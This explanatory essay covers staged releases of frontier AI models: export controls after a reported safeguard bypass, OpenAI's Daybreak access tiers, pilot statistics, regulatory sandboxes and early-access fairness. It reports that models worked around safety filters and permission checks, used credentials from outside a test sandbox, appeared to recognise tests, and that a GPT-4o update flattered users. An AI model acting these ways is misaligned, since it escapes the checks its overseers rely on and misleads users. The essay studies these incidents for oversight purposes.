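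This is the right comparison, because a bypass adds little risk if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. However, Anthropic made the comparison and had an interest in the result. The comparison covered only the examples in Amazon's report, so a more determined attacker might get further with the same method. The government's process was limited too. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was obstructing legitimate defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

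Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back online worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could approve its users by name.

Before the controls were lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these terms or if circumstances change.

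The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but may have to withdraw it from everyone if it cannot tell groups of users apart. Checking the nationality of every ordinary customer would be intrusive. A developer can more reasonably verify the much smaller group of organisations that get reduced safeguards and record each one's country.

Anthropic and the government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would apparently have scored low on the first two measures. But such a scale would have helped in June only if the government had accepted it beforehand.

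### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through the early stages much faster with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its Critical level for cyber ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and API customers "in the coming days". OpenAI held back only the advanced cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that these went at first to a small group of "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government.

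OpenAI planned to widen this group once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", which is not a measurable condition. It could have required, for example, that the filters interrupt no more than 2% of the testers' legitimate tasks and that a new round of attacks on the filters produce no universal jailbreak.

OpenAI also monitors Astra after release, much as it does internally, and automatically stops any action that appears unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues, while a task that runs through the API stops. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

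Daybreak has two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that the Blue tier removes some filters for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. The Red tier adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity. Applicants must prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and sign legal declarations about how they will use the models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

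In August, OpenAI tested both tiers on a set of sensitive requests, such as getting past a login or building a chain of exploits.

| Model and access | Sensitive requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Blue access makes almost no difference on these requests, because the general model still refuses them even without the extra filters. This is appropriate if Blue members only need to analyse attacks. But a defender who has to prove that a flaw is real before a supplier will repair it may need Red access. OpenAI has to vet Red members much more carefully, because a criminal who got into that tier could use a model that refuses very little.

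Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got a model of that class, while Astra's first customers had it for only days before general access. Some of this difference is reasonable because OpenAI had already delayed Astra to test and strengthen its safeguards. But a few days with selected customers will reveal only faults that occur often.

### What a pilot can find

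Suppose the coding agent does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 sessions. If sessions are independent, the formula for an attacker's repeated attempts also gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in a given number of sessions.

| Sessions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% |

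If an agent fails in about one of every 10,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions would miss the failure about 90% of the time. A pilot of 30,000 sessions would find at least one case about 95% of the time, and 1,000 people who each used the agent once a day could complete it in a month. If the company skipped the pilot and customers ran a million sessions a day, they would encounter about 100 failures on the first day.

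The company can also admit customers gradually. If it starts with 1% of the expected million daily sessions, it will run 30,000 sessions in three days and see about three failures, compared with about 300 under full access. Three cases may be an acceptable way to discover a fault such as a deleted file, but even one attack on a stranger's server may be too many, so developers should look for faults of that kind in closed test environments first.

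Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored in internal use. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce many in one session. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of such behaviour, about 0.5% of 50-completion sessions would include it. A developer should therefore check whether a published rate is per response, per task or per user before using it to plan a pilot.

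#### When the pilot's users differ from later ones

The calculation assumes that the pilot's users resemble later customers. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of sessions that involve Fortran, a programming language common in scientific software, and never in others. If 1% of all later sessions involve Fortran, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000. But if nobody in the pilot uses Fortran, even a million sessions will not reveal the fault. If half the laboratory's sessions involve Fortran, its staff will probably find the fault within 600 sessions. A few partners who do unusual work can therefore be more useful than thousands of additional typical users.

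#### When nobody recognises the failure

A pilot also fails if people see the fault but do not recognise it. If users and monitors notice only one failure in ten, a pilot of 30,000 sessions has about a 26% chance of revealing the fault, and the company would need 300,000 sessions to get back to a 95% chance.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it agree with users far too readily, even when this fed their anger or encouraged rash decisions. The small group of users who tried the update beforehand liked it, and automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. User approval was a misleading measure because people tend to like being agreed with. Three days after the release, OpenAI began restoring the previous version,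 which took about a day.

OpenAI could switch back that quickly because it still had the older version. A developer should keep the previous version ready to run, practise the switch before each release, and name someone who may order it without waiting for a meeting. Switching back does not undo what the model has already done. If the coding agent has inserted a flaw into customers' programs, the company needs records showing which customers to warn.

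Pilots also have an advantage over conduct tests because the model does real work, which is less likely to look like a test. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weak sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also suggested that it was being tested more often than those of recent Claude models other than Fable 5.2, which has the same weights. Monitoring the model during a limited release can help show whether the improvement holds outside tests.

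### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulator can supervise the pilot of a narrower product, such as a tool that sorts job applications or summarises X-ray reports. This legal arrangement is called a regulatory sandbox. It is unrelated to the closed computing environments, also called sandboxes, in which developers run agents.

Under the EU AI Act, every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, which it may share with other states. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. In a sandbox, a company and the authority running the sandbox agree on a plan for a limited period of development and testing, which may include real-world conditions. The authority gives advice and can stop the trial if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot reduce. At the end, the authority writes a report, which the company can use as evidence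 that it complies with the act.

A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith pays no administrative fines for breaking the act during the trial, but it remains liable for harm to other people. This division is sensible because the company can discuss legal doubts openly with the authority and still has a reason to protect the people in the trial.

The act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a maker of recruitment software will have only four months to apply, complete a trial and correct any faults.

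The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, has piloted a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. In December 2024 it chose five products, including software that drafts part of a radiology report, a tool that answers doctors' questions from clinical guidelines and a service that monitors AI in hospitals. The pilot ended in 2025, and a second round with seven products followed. Taking part did not mean a product was approved. The results were mainly lessons about how to test for invented facts, explain a prediction to a doctor and monitor a product after sale. These lessons can help later applicants, but they do not show whether the sandbox made any product safer.

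An older British programme, the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox for financial products, began in 2016. The authority received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 went on to test their products. It limited how many customers took part and required each firm to plan how to end its test without harming them. About 90% of the firms that completed the first round then moved towards a wider launch. However, the authority had selected promising firms, so many of them might have succeeded without its help.

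Regulatory sandboxes suit products with a single purpose. An authority can watch a radiology tool being used on a few thousand scans and compare its reports with those of doctors. No comparable sample exists for a general-purpose model that people use for law, medicine and programming. In the example, a regulator could sensibly supervise the laboratory's trial on flood-forecasting code, but the trial would reveal little about what other customers might do with the agent.

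### Who gets access first

The choice of trusted partners is the least transparent part of the 2026 releases. OpenAI declined to name Astra's alpha testers, and the federal government has not published the framework under which officials help developers choose partners. A company that is left out therefore cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked the right contacts.

Security concerns justify withholding partners' names, but not the rest of this secrecy. A list of partners would show attackers whose accounts to steal, and outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced it. A developer can still publish its criteria, the number of applicants it accepts and a way to appeal without telling attackers anything useful. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says security teams and life scientists can apply,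 whereas Glasswing relied on invitations.

Early access also favours large firms. Most of Glasswing's launch partners are among the world's biggest technology companies, and they can improve their products while smaller competitors wait. The counterargument is that these firms maintain software that billions of people use, so a repair by Apple or Microsoft also protects people outside Glasswing. The Linux Foundation's participation extends this benefit to free software. OpenAI has also begun finding and repairing flaws in open-source programs at its own expense. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, one such effort produced patches for 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per flaw, a small sum for OpenAI but probably too much for volunteer maintainers.

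This reply is convincing for repairs to shared software, but it does not justify giving the same large firms months of exclusive use for ordinary programming or research. Developers can avoid that by limiting early access to defensive work. The reply also fails for a foreign hospital whose software supplier is excluded because of the supplier's nationality. After the suspension of Fable 5, some European lawmakers described Washington's power over access as a "kill switch".

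The most difficult objection is that the defenders' head start may be too short to matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model catches up, attackers can use it with its safeguards removed. Suppose a partner needs 30 days to find a flaw, its supplier needs 45 days to repair it, and customers take another 60 days to install the repair. That is 135 days, which is more than four months. Some security researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without safeguards.

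The four-month figure measures general ability, and the gap in hacking ability may be longer or shorter. Even a short head start gives defenders lasting benefits, because a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker whichever model they use. There is some evidence of this at the browser maker Mozilla, where engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in Firefox. He also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery results, so defenders have to repeat the search with each new model.

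A browser is an especially favourable case because it usually updates itself within days. A water utility may wait for planned maintenance to update its control software, so a flaw can remain open there long after the supplier has repaired it. In the example, the company should therefore include makers of control software among its first partners and reserve some places for small utilities, with free use of the agent and help installing repairs. It could hold back general access until most of these utilities have installed the most important repairs, or until an open model can find the same flaws. After that, delay would do little to stop the gang and would keep the agent from other utilities that need it to find their own flaws.
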